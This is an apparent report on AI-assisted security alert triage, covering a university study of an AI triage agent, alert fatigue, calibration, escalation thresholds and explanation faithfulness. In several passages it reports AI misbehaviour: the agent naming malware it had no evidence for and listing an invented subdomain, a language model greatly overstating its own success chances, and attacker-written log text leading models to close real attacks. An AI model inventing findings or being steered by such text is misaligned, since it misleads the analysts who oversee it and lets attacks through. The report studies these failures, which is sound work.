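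The university's agent made a mistake that shows why observations and inferences need separate fields. An alert reported that a Windows computer had contacted a public service that shows users their own internet address. Some password-stealing malware uses such services, so the alert included a link to a page about one malware sample as background. Nothing connected the sample to this computer. The agent noted in its draft that it had found no matching activity there, but still named the malware as though it were on the machine. The analyst closed the ticket as benign.

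The source record helps analysts catch evidence that the agent invented. In another ticket, the agent listed a suspicious subdomain that appeared neither in the alert nor in any of its search results. It looked like a real finding, and the analyst discovered the problem only by asking where the domain had come from. If the ticket had linked each real observation to its log entry, the missing link would have been obvious. This works only if the software that runs the searches creates the links, because the model could also invent a log reference.

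An alert needs a "not checked" field because "no suspicious activity found" can mean that a search found nothing, failed or was never run. One university analyst pointed out that the agent's search had come back empty because it covered only one type of log. A tool may also lack access to the fact that would explain the activity. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports interviews with 21 practitioners from seven SOCs. One described a flood of unusual network traffic that the networking team at the next desks couldn't explain. It came from a new security tool that somebody had installed without telling the SOC.

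Showing the evidence against a verdict makes the verdict easier to overrule. On seven of the university's tickets, the agent's draft classified an alert as malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. Five of these disagreements were about how much an address's clean reputation should count against traffic that matched a malicious pattern. In four of the five, the firewall had already blocked the traffic. The agent's drafts mentioned the clean reputation, so the analysts could give it more weight without finding it themselves.

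The last field should describe the current state of the machine as well as the proposed change. On two tickets, analysts deleted the agent's recommendation because somebody had already disabled the account or the firewall had already dropped the traffic. *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* recommends that tools also list the responses they rejected. For the laptop, one alternative would be useful, such as blocking the external address and leaving the laptop online, but a complete list would probably be too long to read on every alert.

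Even the six fields take time to read. If the better version takes 40 seconds and the poor one takes 5, reading the 293 alerts in the earlier example would take almost three hours longer. A tool could save some of that time by hiding the source records behind links. Hiding "evidence against" and "not checked" would be worse, since those fields are the most likely to change the analyst's decision. The argument for this layout comes from individual mistakes like the ones above, not from a trial in which analysts used both versions, so how many errors it would prevent is unknown.

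### What analysts kept from an AI agent's reports

In the university study, six analysts used the AI agent on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026, and three of them handled 100 of the tickets. Banstola and colleagues compared each closing report with the agent's draft to see which parts the analysts had accepted. Analysts reused at least some of the draft's content on 91% of tickets, but kept its verdict on only 67% and its recommendation on 69%.

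The recommendation figure is inflated by 38 drafts with a benign verdict, which proposed no action for an analyst to reject. Analysts kept the recommendation on 36 of the other 70 tickets, or about half. Readers can also use the published counts to work out what happened to each kind of verdict.

| Agent's draft verdict | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
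| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts, 34 of them to a less severe one. They overturned none of the 38 benign verdicts. That may be because the agent was right every time, which is plausible in a queue where most alerts are harmless. But the analysts may also have missed wrongly cleared attacks, as analysts in the Microsoft trial often did.

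On 26 tickets, analysts deleted the agent's statements of uncertainty from its draft and closed the alert as benign. They often had good reason. Fifteen of these alerts involved a web address typical of Cloudflare tunnels, which let people reach a computer on an internal network from outside. The analysts knew that such tunnels were common at the university, where students run their own devices, but the agent had no tool for finding this out.

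The alert text for this pattern also warns that attackers use these tunnels to control malware. The analysts' knowledge gave them reason to think an attack was unlikely, but not to rule one out for any particular device. Once that uncertainty is gone from the report, a later reader can't tell whether the analyst investigated the tunnel or assumed it belonged to a student. With a short note such as "student device, tunnels are common here", the reader could tell.

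#### Why screenshots persuaded the analysts

At first, the agent presented its lookup results as text. The text was correct, but analysts were unwilling to accept it, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The researchers then changed the lookup software to save an image of each results page and attach it to the draft. The language model could produce only text, so it could not have made the image. Analysts could now see the reputation service's page themselves and no longer had to trust the model's description of it.

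Analysts may also have liked the screenshots because the agent was taking over a tedious part of their job. They had always attached screenshots to their own reports, and the people who reviewed those reports expected them. After the change, analysts kept at least some of the agent's screenshots on 90% of tickets.

The growth in use is better evidence than the rise in similarity between drafts and final reports. Analysts chose to run the agent on three tickets in the first four weeks and on 105 in the next nine. Median similarity rose from 50% before the change to 96.7% after it, but only three tickets came before the change. The analyst reused nearly the whole draft on one of those three, which is compatible with a true rate of such reuse anywhere from about 1% to 91%. That range includes the 55% found afterwards.

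But over those months, analysts also got used to the agent, the researchers switched models and revised the report layout, and some analysts wrote their own instructions for the agent. Median similarity was 98.2% on tickets with an analyst's own instructions and 69.8% on tickets with the original ones, so the custom instructions could account for part of the increase.

A screenshot proves only that a page displayed certain results for a certain search. The screenshot of the search that covered the wrong logs was also genuine, and it was useful because the analyst could see what the agent had searched. An image that shows the results without the query and the time range is therefore much harder to verify.

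#### Why high reuse doesn't settle the question of trust

Banstola and colleagues suggest that their observations ease the concern about over-trust, because analysts were suspicious of the drafts until they had screenshots, changed verdicts they disagreed with, and caught some of the agent's mistakes. This is good evidence that the analysts read the drafts, but it doesn't show that they read them closely enough.

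An agreement rate doesn't measure whether analysts are right, so these figures would be the same if two of the 38 benign drafts had been missed attacks that the analysts approved. Banstola and colleagues propose hiring independent analysts to redo some of the tickets.

Having independent analysts redo the benign cases would help, but it would take many tickets. Even if they redid all 38 perfectly and found no attacks, missed attacks could still make up almost 8% of such tickets, at the 95% confidence level. When attacks are rare, planting known ones in the queue is a faster way to find out whether attacks are being missed.

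### Many alerts and few attacks

Alert fatigue is the decline in analysts' attention and judgment when they handle too many alerts that need no action. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* defines it by thresholds, such as a false positive rate or a loss of decision quality greater than a particular SOC can tolerate. On this definition, a number of alerts that exhausts one team could be manageable for another.

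*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analyzes 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at an American supercomputing center. The center's nine-person security team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, or 2,700 to 15,000 per person. About 0.01% were connected to successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attacks, and 49% were "benign triggers", which correctly identify an event that has a legitimate explanation.

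The term comes from interviews by Alahmadi and colleagues. One practitioner told them that 99% of the SOC's alarms were false positives, but the researchers concluded that most alarms analysts describe this way are benign triggers. For example, a rule that detects outdated versions of Java works correctly at a company that has to keep one for an old system, but nobody there needs the alert. A more accurate detector would still raise it, so the analyst or the tool needs information about the old system. Likewise, the detector is right that the laptop contacts the address every minute, but the reason is still unknown.

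This distinction may partly explain a disagreement in the research. An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that SOC staff did not consider false positives a major problem. Staff who use the term only for malfunctioning detectors could hold that view and still be overwhelmed by alerts. But the distinction can't be the whole explanation, because in a survey of 20 practitioners by Alahmadi and colleagues, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives even though the question defined a false positive as a detection when there was no security event.

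In 2013, malware was stealing card data from customers of the retailer Target. The company's security operations center (SOC) in Bangalore escalated an alarm about the malware to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. People often blame cases like this on alert fatigue. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the alarm may have met with skepticism, but they are guessing at what the staff were thinking. Clearer alerts can't help with attacks that raise no alerts. Of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues matched against network alerts, 4 were undetectable from those alerts.

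Rare attacks are hard to spot, even for people who are not tired. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Hacking The Human*, an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock, tested it with an email task and found that attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up only 1% of messages. Accuracy fell roughly logarithmically as attacks became rarer, so a drop in the attack rate from 2% to 1% would reduce accuracy about as much as a drop from 20% to 10%. The security company Kaspersky points out that the sample was small, with 33 participants, all students. The exact shape of the curve may therefore not hold for professionals.

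A filter can therefore make the person who reviews what remains either better or worse at noticing attacks. Removing harmless events should help, because attacks become more common among the remaining events, but removing most of the attacks, as a good email filter does, makes the rest harder to notice. In the worked example with 10,000 events, about a third of the alerts are real attacks, but the 9,707 events without an alert contain only 5. Anyone who samples those 9,707 events to estimate how many attacks the tool misses will probably overlook some and overrate the tool. The SOC could correct the estimate by planting a few known attacks in the sample.

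### How ordering, grouping and exclusions hide alerts

A SOC that gets thousands of alerts a day has to decide which ones people will see. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) describes the usual methods, which include classifying alerts, ranking them and grouping related ones. It repeats a criticism that the machine-learning versions are "end of pipe" solutions, because they accept a large volume of poor alerts and try to cope with it afterwards. Better detection rules would reduce the volume at the source, but a SOC will still need to decide the order in which to read the remaining alerts.

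When analysts don't have time to read every alert, the order of the alerts determines which ones they see. If they read 132 of the 293 alerts in the worked example, the other 161 go unread. If the tool ranks alerts by the importance of the machine, the alert about the laptop goes near the bottom, and analysts may never reach it as new alerts about servers arrive above it. This helps an attacker who starts with a laptop and uses it to reach the servers.

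Reserving some reading time for alerts below the cut would reduce this risk. If the ranking puts 80 of the 95 real attacks in the top 132 alerts, the other 161 contain 15, and reading 12 of those 161 at random would find about one. Little would be lost by skipping the last 12 alerts above the cut to make time for this, because they are probably not much more likely to be real than the ones just below it. The SOC could also use the random picks to keep a running estimate of how many real attacks fall below the cut.

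Grouping can save much more time, as one attack on the supercomputing center shows. In November 2021 an attacker broke into a server through a misconfigured database and used it to scan and attack other computers. Yang and colleagues connected 1,101 alerts with the attack, and 1,069 of them were for attempts by the compromised server to log in to outside websites. Grouping these would save an analyst from reading the same alert 1,069 times. But a group named after its most common alert would hide the seven alerts for password guessing against other machines. Grouping by source would also separate the 1,100 alerts about the server from the only one about the attacker's address. A group is safer if its heading lists every type of alert it contains, with a count, and if it links to groups that involve the same machines.

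Exclusions hide alerts more permanently. An exclusion is a condition that makes a detection rule ignore certain events, usually because they have caused false alarms. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) traced exclusions through nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. The maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. The researchers estimated that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years, and most removals happened within the first year.

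This is probably because people review a rule when it raises too many alerts, and an exclusion stops the alerts that would have prompted a review. An old exclusion isn't necessarily a mistake, since a backup program can stay harmless for years. But the maintainers did not seem to revisit the riskiest exclusions sooner. Exclusions lasted about as long on rules that were the collection's only defense against an attack technique as on rules with alternatives. There were only 71 in the first group, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. SigmaHQ is also a shared collection, and individual SOCs may maintain their own exclusions better or worse.

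How an exclusion identifies harmless activity matters as much as how long it lasts. Suppose an analyst finds that the laptop's connections come from a legitimate update program, syncagent.exe, and excludes any program with that name. An attacker can then avoid the alert by giving malware the same name. If the exclusion instead requires the program to be in a protected system folder, the attacker first needs permission to write there. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that 64.1% of exclusions based on file paths were of the weaker kind, which any program with the right filename could satisfy. They recommend starting reviews with the 12.3% that are both easy to satisfy and broad, covering whole folders or patterns of names.

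AI agents let analysts create exclusions in plain language. One university analyst told the agent that everything ending in the university's domain was "not malicious". That may have been useful context within a single investigation. But analysts could also save standing instructions for the agent, and the same sentence saved there would lead it to clear any university computer that an attacker had taken over. A SOC can search its detection rules for exclusions, but an exclusion in an analyst's personal instructions is easy to overlook. Exclusions in either place would be easier to review if each had an expiry date and a running count of the alerts it affects.

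Some false alarms cannot be filtered out safely. A practitioner told Alahmadi and colleagues about a customer that sold a product called a "drop table", apparently a folding side table. Every sale set off an alarm, because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers type into web forms to delete data. Ignoring the phrase in orders would also have hidden attacks entered through the order form. Grouping the alarms would be safer. A single daily line could show the number of alarms beside the number of tables sold. It would take a few seconds to read, and an analyst could investigate whenever the two numbers differed.

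## Showing how confident the tool is

The laptop alert could also show a confidence figure, but "90% confidence" means little until the analyst knows what the 90% measures. The figure also has to match how often the tool is right, and the analyst has to know how likely an attack must be to justify escalating.

### Five meanings of "confidence"

Security tools use the word for at least five things, which can differ for the same alert.

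| Meaning | For the laptop alert |
|---|---|
| Probability of attack | 15% of alerts like this one are attacks. |
| Reliability of the verdict | The verdict is "harmless", and 85% of such verdicts are right. |
| Severity | An attacker could copy one salesperson's files, so the severity is medium. |
| Agreement among detectors | Two of three detectors flagged the connections. |
| A language model's statement about itself | The model's report ends with "I am 90% confident". |

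A 15% probability of attack and a "harmless" verdict that is 85% reliable describe the same situation, but an interface might label one "low confidence" and the other "high confidence". Severity needs its own field, because a single "high" could mean either that nuisance software is almost certainly present or that somebody may have taken over a domain controller. Agreement among detectors is strong evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. If they all rely on the same list of suspicious addresses, one bad entry will cause the same error in all of them.

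In its Defender products, which can isolate computers automatically, Microsoft uses "confidence" to mean the reliability of a whole detector. For containment actions, it keeps the share of a detector's flags that are correct at 99% or higher. This is an average, so a single flag on an unusual network could be much less certain.

### Calibration

A tool is calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens. Of the alerts it gives a 15% probability of attack, about 15% should be attacks. To check this, a SOC can take past alerts with known outcomes, sort them into bins by stated probability, and compare the average stated probability in each bin with the share that were attacks. A reliability diagram plots one point per bin, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the actual share on the vertical axis. A calibrated tool's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal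 mean the stated probabilities are too high.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved mathematics problems that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to give a probability for each. They excluded 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model solved 9 of the other 87, although its probabilities implied that it would solve about 54.

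| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

Each row gives one point on the diagram, and all five lie far below the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the gaps in one number. With *n* for the number of cases in a bin, *N* for the total, *s* for the average stated probability and *r* for the actual share,

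ECE = sum over bins of (*n*/*N*) × |*s* − *r*|.

The stated probabilities were too high by about 51 percentage points on average. The request may have inflated them, because the model had to supply 100 problems with a probability of 50% or more, whether or not it could find that many.

The probabilities were still useful for ranking. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems that it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. A forecaster who gave every problem a 10% chance would have been almost perfectly calibrated but wouldn't have helped anyone choose which ones to try. A SOC can use a tool that only ranks well to order its alert queue, but it needs calibrated probabilities to decide how far down the queue to read.

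Calibration is harder to check in a SOC than in mathematics. Attacks are rare, so high-probability bins may contain very few cases, as in the last row of the table. The SOC also learns the outcome only for alerts that somebody investigates, which may exclude most low-scoring alerts.

### When attacks become rarer or more common

Calibration can fail even if the tool and the attackers' methods stay the same, because the probability of attack depends partly on the base rate. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes the problem using Bayes' theorem. The correction is simplest in odds, where a probability *p* becomes *p*/(1 − *p*). If the base rate changes from *b* to *c*, and attacks and harmless events otherwise look the same as before,

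new odds = old odds × [*c*/(1 − *c*)] ÷ [*b*/(1 − *b*)].

Suppose a vendor trains a tool on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, and the tool gives the laptop alert a 90% probability of attack, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of the SOC's events are malicious, the corrected odds are 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%.

The calculation is easy but requires an estimate of the SOC's own base rate. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), a study of chess-playing AI agents, omits this standard correction because its results would then have depended on an assumed base rate.

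Conditions can also change within a day. *VX-One* (2026) reports that a security triage tool still ranked events almost perfectly during denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic, but its calibration error reached 0.127. Refitting the probabilities reduced the error to 0.029, but this used labels from the same day, which a SOC would not have had in time.

*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) proposes a score that does not depend on the base rate. A score of 0.1% would mean that one in a thousand harmless events looks at least as suspicious. Harmless activity changes more slowly than attacks, so the score can keep its meaning when the vendor retrains the model. In Berlin's test, the actual false-positive rate was within 2.3% of the intended rate for scores from 0.1% to 10%.

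However, analysts could easily misread such a score as a 99.9% chance of an attack. If one event in 10,000 is malicious, only about 9% of the alerts at this setting are real, even if the tool catches every attack.

### The escalation threshold

Even a calibrated probability does not tell an analyst what to do. That also depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability of attack, C_FN the cost of closing a real attack and C_FP the cost of escalating a harmless alert. Closing the alert has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN, and escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Escalating is at least as good when

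(1 − *p*) × C_FP ≤ *p* × C_FN.

Solving for *p* gives the lowest probability at which the analyst should escalate:

t* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed attack has a loss of 10 and a false alarm has a loss of 1, the escalation threshold t* is 1/11, or about 0.091. An analyst should therefore escalate the laptop alert, which has a 0.15 probability of being an attack. Closing it has an expected loss of 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, compared with 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 for escalating it. An interface that labels every probability below 0.5 "low confidence" would encourage the analyst to close the alert, despite the higher expected loss.

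Whether to escalate an alert depends on how much more harmful a missed attack is than a false alarm, and that ratio is usually a guess. If the probability of an attack is 0.15, escalating is better only when a missed attack is more than about 5.7 times as harmful as a false alarm, so at a ratio of 5 to 1, closing the alert is better. For a domain controller with a ratio of 100 to 1, the threshold for escalating is a probability of about 0.01. An interface could show the threshold next to the probability, for example "15% chance of attack, escalate above 9%", and use a different threshold for each kind of machine.

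The formula assumes that escalating an attack prevents all of the harm, but analysts miss some attacks that they investigate. If they miss 17%, as the unaided analysts in the Microsoft trial did, the threshold rises only to 0.108. The formula also assumes that analysts have time for every alert above the threshold, which matters more. If they don't, they should start with the alerts that have the highest expected cost of closing. If an alert about a domain controller has a 2% chance of being an attack that would cost 1,000, closing it has an expected cost of 20, so it should come before the laptop alert, which has an expected cost of 1.5.

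### Testing the threshold without analysts

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose building this threshold into the interface. They simulated the effect with UNSW-NB15, a public collection of labeled network traffic, and two common statistical models, logistic regression and a random forest. They compared three displays:

- The baseline shows only the verdict. The simulation escalates alerts at 0.5 or above.
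- The "misaligned" display shows uncalibrated confidence. The simulation escalates alerts at 0.7 or above.
- The "aligned" display shows calibrated confidence, a level of uncertainty and a recommendation. The simulation escalates alerts at 0.091 or above, and any alert between 0.45 and 0.55.

| Model | Display | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Baseline | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
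| | Misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| | Aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Baseline | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| | Misaligned | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| | Aligned | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

Compared with the baseline, the aligned display reduces the cost by a factor of about 6 for logistic regression and 15 for the random forest. These reductions are large, but they come from changing the rule for escalating alerts. No analysts took part, and a study with 40 people is planned but has not been run.

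Chowdhury and Tanvir conclude that misaligned confidence displays increase the number of missed attacks. But they modeled these displays by assuming that analysts who see raw confidence escalate an alert only when it is above 0.7. Raising the threshold on the same scores can never reduce the number of missed attacks, so this assumption guarantees much of the result. Even so, with the random forest, the misaligned display misses 109 more attacks than the baseline but avoids 4,353 false alarms, which makes its combined penalty for missed attacks and false alarms slightly lower.

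The extra rule for uncertain alerts changes nothing, because every alert between 0.45 and 0.55 is above the 0.091 threshold and the simulation would already have escalated it. The rule could matter only if the threshold were above 0.45, which would require treating a missed attack as less than about 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. To be useful, the rule would have to cover alerts just below the actual threshold, such as those between 0.05 and 0.091.

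The aligned display combines calibration with a lower threshold, so the simulation can't separate their effects. The simulation does show how poorly a threshold of 0.5 can perform when a missed attack is weighted ten times as heavily as a false alarm. It is still unknown whether a different display would lead analysts to use a better threshold.

### Numbers, bands, words, frequencies and abstention

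The same 15% can appear on the screen in several ways, or the tool can decline to give a verdict.

| Format | The laptop alert | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 15% chance of attack | It looks precise even if the tool is badly calibrated. |
| Band | Low | It can hide which side of the threshold the alert is on. |
| Words | Probably harmless | People interpret the same words differently. |
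| Frequency | 30 of 200 past alerts with similar scores were attacks | It requires a record of similar alerts and their outcomes. |
| Abstention | No verdict, needs an analyst | It adds to the analyst's queue. |

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested confidence shown as a frequency with 72 online workers, who predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Some saw a message that the model was correct "N times out of 10" on similar cases. These workers switched to the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, as a designer would want, but their final answers were no more accurate.

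The likely reason is that the same cases were difficult for both the model and the participants. Participants were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, so they gained nothing by rejecting its least certain answers. Analysts may do better because they often have local knowledge that the tool lacks. The experiment also didn't compare frequencies with percentages, so it can't show which format works better.

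Expressing uncertainty in words had a clearer benefit in *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024). The experiment gave 404 people eight medical questions, most with answers from an AI search engine that was wrong half the time. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". That group agreed with the AI less often than people who saw AI answers without such phrases (75% compared with 81%) and gave more correct answers (73% compared with 64%). People with no AI did about as well, at 74%. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had smaller effects that could have been due to chance.

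Kim and colleagues added the phrases at random, so answers that expressed uncertainty were no more likely to be wrong than the others. The phrases helped largely because the AI was wrong so often that general caution improved accuracy. Within the group, they raised accuracy by about 8 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 3 points when the AI was right. On these rough estimates, random warnings would help only if the tool were wrong more than about a quarter of the time. Warnings that appeared mainly on wrong answers could help users of a much more accurate tool.

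How often people rely on an answer also depends on the phrase that introduces it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers introduced by "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and on those introduced by "I'm quite sure it's" 92% of the time, although many writers would use the phrases interchangeably. All of the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so smaller differences may be noise. People may also delete such phrases before the next reader sees them, as analysts in the university study did with the agent's statements of uncertainty.

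Longer answers can also raise people's confidence in them. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a language model's answers were right. People gave higher estimates after reading longer explanations, but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers selected responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate, but their own answers to the questions did not.

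Accuracy improved only in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, perhaps because their participants could look things up. Those who saw the "I'm not sure" phrases searched the internet for 34% of the uncertain answers, compared with 23% of the others. Participants in the other two experiments had little information besides the AI's answer and what they already knew. If this is the reason, a low-confidence alert will help an analyst most when it also suggests what to check next, such as whether the IT department installed the program on the laptop.

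A general accuracy figure is a poor substitute for information about the individual case. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time, but the participants themselves were right only 50% of the time after seeing its answers. The more confident they already were in their own answer, the less likely they were to adopt a conflicting one from the AI.

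None of these experiments tested bands. A sensible design would place the boundary at the escalation threshold, so the label matches the recommended decision. But then alerts at 0.09 and 0.10 would look very different, even though they are almost equally likely to be attacks.

#### When the tool gives no verdict

A tool that abstains leaves the decision to the analyst. One way to abstain is conformal prediction, in which the tool returns every label it can't rule out, with a target of including the correct one in, for example, 90% of cases. If both "attack" and "harmless" remain, an analyst decides. According to *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026), a model that ranks the correct label poorly can reach its target only by returning more labels. A SOC could therefore meet a 90% target and still have to investigate nearly every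 alert. The target is also an average, so if 1% of alerts are attacks, a tool could meet it while labeling every attack "harmless".

Whether a tool abstains should depend on how harmful each possible error would be, as well as on the probability of each label. *VX-One* gives an example in which a tool assigns probabilities of 55%, 40% and 5% to three possible labels. Based on the highest probability alone, the tool would choose the 55% label, but abstaining is the better choice if errors involving the 40% label are three times as harmful as others.

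### How well language models state their own uncertainty

Language models differ greatly in how well they estimate the probability that their answers are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, asking for an answer and the probability that it was right. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and guessing among four options while always stating 25% gives an expected score of 0.1875.

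Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. These models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, but the mathematics study found that a newer model was severely overconfident on a much harder task.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues also conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. This is weak evidence that the two abilities diverge, because the models in question have the same published score, and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. The contrast with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is more informative. It gave nearly every answer either about 25% or between 80% and 100%, and scored 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range and was right more often when it stated a higher probability. A SOC that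 switches models therefore can't assume that "90%" will keep its meaning.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model's stated confidence is only more generated text, which reflects how people express confidence rather than how often they are right. That may explain why the numbers are often wrong, but they can still be useful, as they were for ranking the mathematics problems. A SOC can treat the stated number as a raw score and calibrate it against the outcomes of its own past alerts.

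Calibrated confidence can still be a poor basis for closing alerts. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) used language models to triage alerts from a simulated company network. The system closed an alert if the model classified it as benign with a confidence of at least 0.7. This removed 90% of the false positives, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks that reached the model.

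The confidence figures could still have been accurate despite those losses. If 10 of every 100 alerts were attacks, the model would close 81 of the 90 harmless alerts and 3 or 4 of the attacks. At least 95% of its closures would be right, as expected from a calibrated model with high confidence, but the SOC would lose about a third of the attacks. Canale also tried a stricter policy, which closed alerts only if the model's confidence was at least 0.9 and a separate risk score was below 0.9. This policy recovered about a third of the lost attacks.

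Requiring better evidence may help more than requiring higher confidence. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of organizing an AI agent's investigation on 1,247 alerts, all with the older model GPT-4.1. All five missed at least 40% of the attack alerts. One common method dismissed 99% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, and 30% when at least one search found something. The agents treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong.

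The researchers then built a system that may dismiss an alert only if it finds evidence that the activity was harmless or has investigated thoroughly enough. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, slightly more than the 18.0% that were related to attacks. The improvement may not come from this rule alone, because the system also uses separate agents to challenge and judge each verdict. Two kinds of website scanning produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, so the results may not apply to other attacks.

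### Weak spots behind a good average

When attacks are rare, a tool can miss many of them and still have high overall accuracy. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 classified 97.1% of the alerts from one dataset correctly. It was right about all 30 harmless alerts but caught only 4 of the 5 attacks. With so few attacks in the test, the share it would catch in the long run could be anywhere from about 38% to 96%.

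Good overall calibration can hide errors on particular kinds of alert in the same way. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 alerts a 10% probability of attack, and 100 of them are attacks. The tool looks perfectly calibrated. But if 900 of the alerts are about laptops and include 45 attacks, and the other 100 are about servers and include 55, the true probability is 5% for laptops and 55% for servers. With a threshold of 9.1%, analysts would escalate every alert, though they should close the laptop ones. With a threshold of 15%, they would close every alert, though they should escalate the server ones. A separate reliability diagram for each kind of machine would reveal the problem, provided each kind had enough attacks to fill the bins.

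*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) found a large gap of this sort in software that detects malicious instructions hidden in text. One detector had a calibration error of 0.06 over all inputs but 0.91 on the attacks alone. The 0.91 measures how far the scores of real attacks fall short of 100%, so it doesn't show poor calibration in the usual sense. If 1% of events were attacks and a tool gave every event a 1% probability, it would be perfectly calibrated and still score 0.99 on this measure. It would also be useless for finding attacks, so a SOC should check the share of attacks caught as well as the calibration error.

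The detectors that Biswas tested gave the attacks they missed an average probability of 1% or less of being an attack. Asking analysts to review alerts with scores near 50% would therefore have caught few of these missed attacks.

### Scores that attackers can influence

A calibrated score describes how often similar events were attacks in the past. Unlike the weather, which doesn't respond to forecasts, attackers can respond to a security tool, and they have a reason to make their next attack resemble events with low scores.

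Suppose that a tool gives 1,000 alerts a month a 5% probability of attack because the program has a valid signature from a software company, and that 50 of them are attacks. The score is accurate, and a SOC with an escalation threshold of 9.1% closes these alerts. If attackers notice this and carry out another 100 attacks with signed malware, 150 of 1,100 such alerts are attacks, or 14%. The SOC should now escalate them, but the tool still displays 5%. Correcting for the higher base rate would not solve this, because it would raise the probability for every alert when only those about signed programs have become more likely to be attacks.

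Language models add another difficulty because attackers write some of the log text the models read. Canale found that misleading text in logs led the models to close even more alerts about real attacks.

A low score deserves more trust when it depends on facts an attacker can't easily change, such as the IT department's record of what it installed, than when it depends on a filename. An alert could show which facts lowered the score. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* recommends recalibrating when the data change rather than at fixed intervals. But the SOC can correct a score only after it has found some of the new attacks.

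## Whether an explanation reflects how the tool decided

Suppose the tool flags the laptop as malicious and explains that every minute the laptop contacts an address that no other machine has contacted in 30 days. An analyst can confirm both facts in the firewall log. But the traffic did not affect the verdict. The tool flagged the laptop because it runs an old version of its remote-access software, and most of the compromised machines in the tool's training data ran that version.

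An explanation is faithful if it names what produced the tool's output. This explanation is unfaithful, even though everything it says about the laptop is correct. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Completeness and usefulness are also separate properties.

| Quality | Question | The laptop explanation |
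|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does it name what produced the verdict? | No, the software version did. |
| Plausibility | Do people find it convincing? | Yes, malware often behaves like this. |
| Completeness | Does it include everything that mattered? | No, it leaves out the version. |
| Usefulness | Does it help the analyst decide correctly? | Perhaps, because the traffic is real evidence. |

The unfaithful explanation may do little harm for this one alert, since the analyst can judge the traffic directly. However, the analyst may mistake the verdict for an expert assessment of the traffic, which the tool never made. The explanation is a larger problem for alerts on other laptops.

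| | Regular connections | No regular connections |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | Flagged | Flagged |
| New version | Not flagged | Not flagged |

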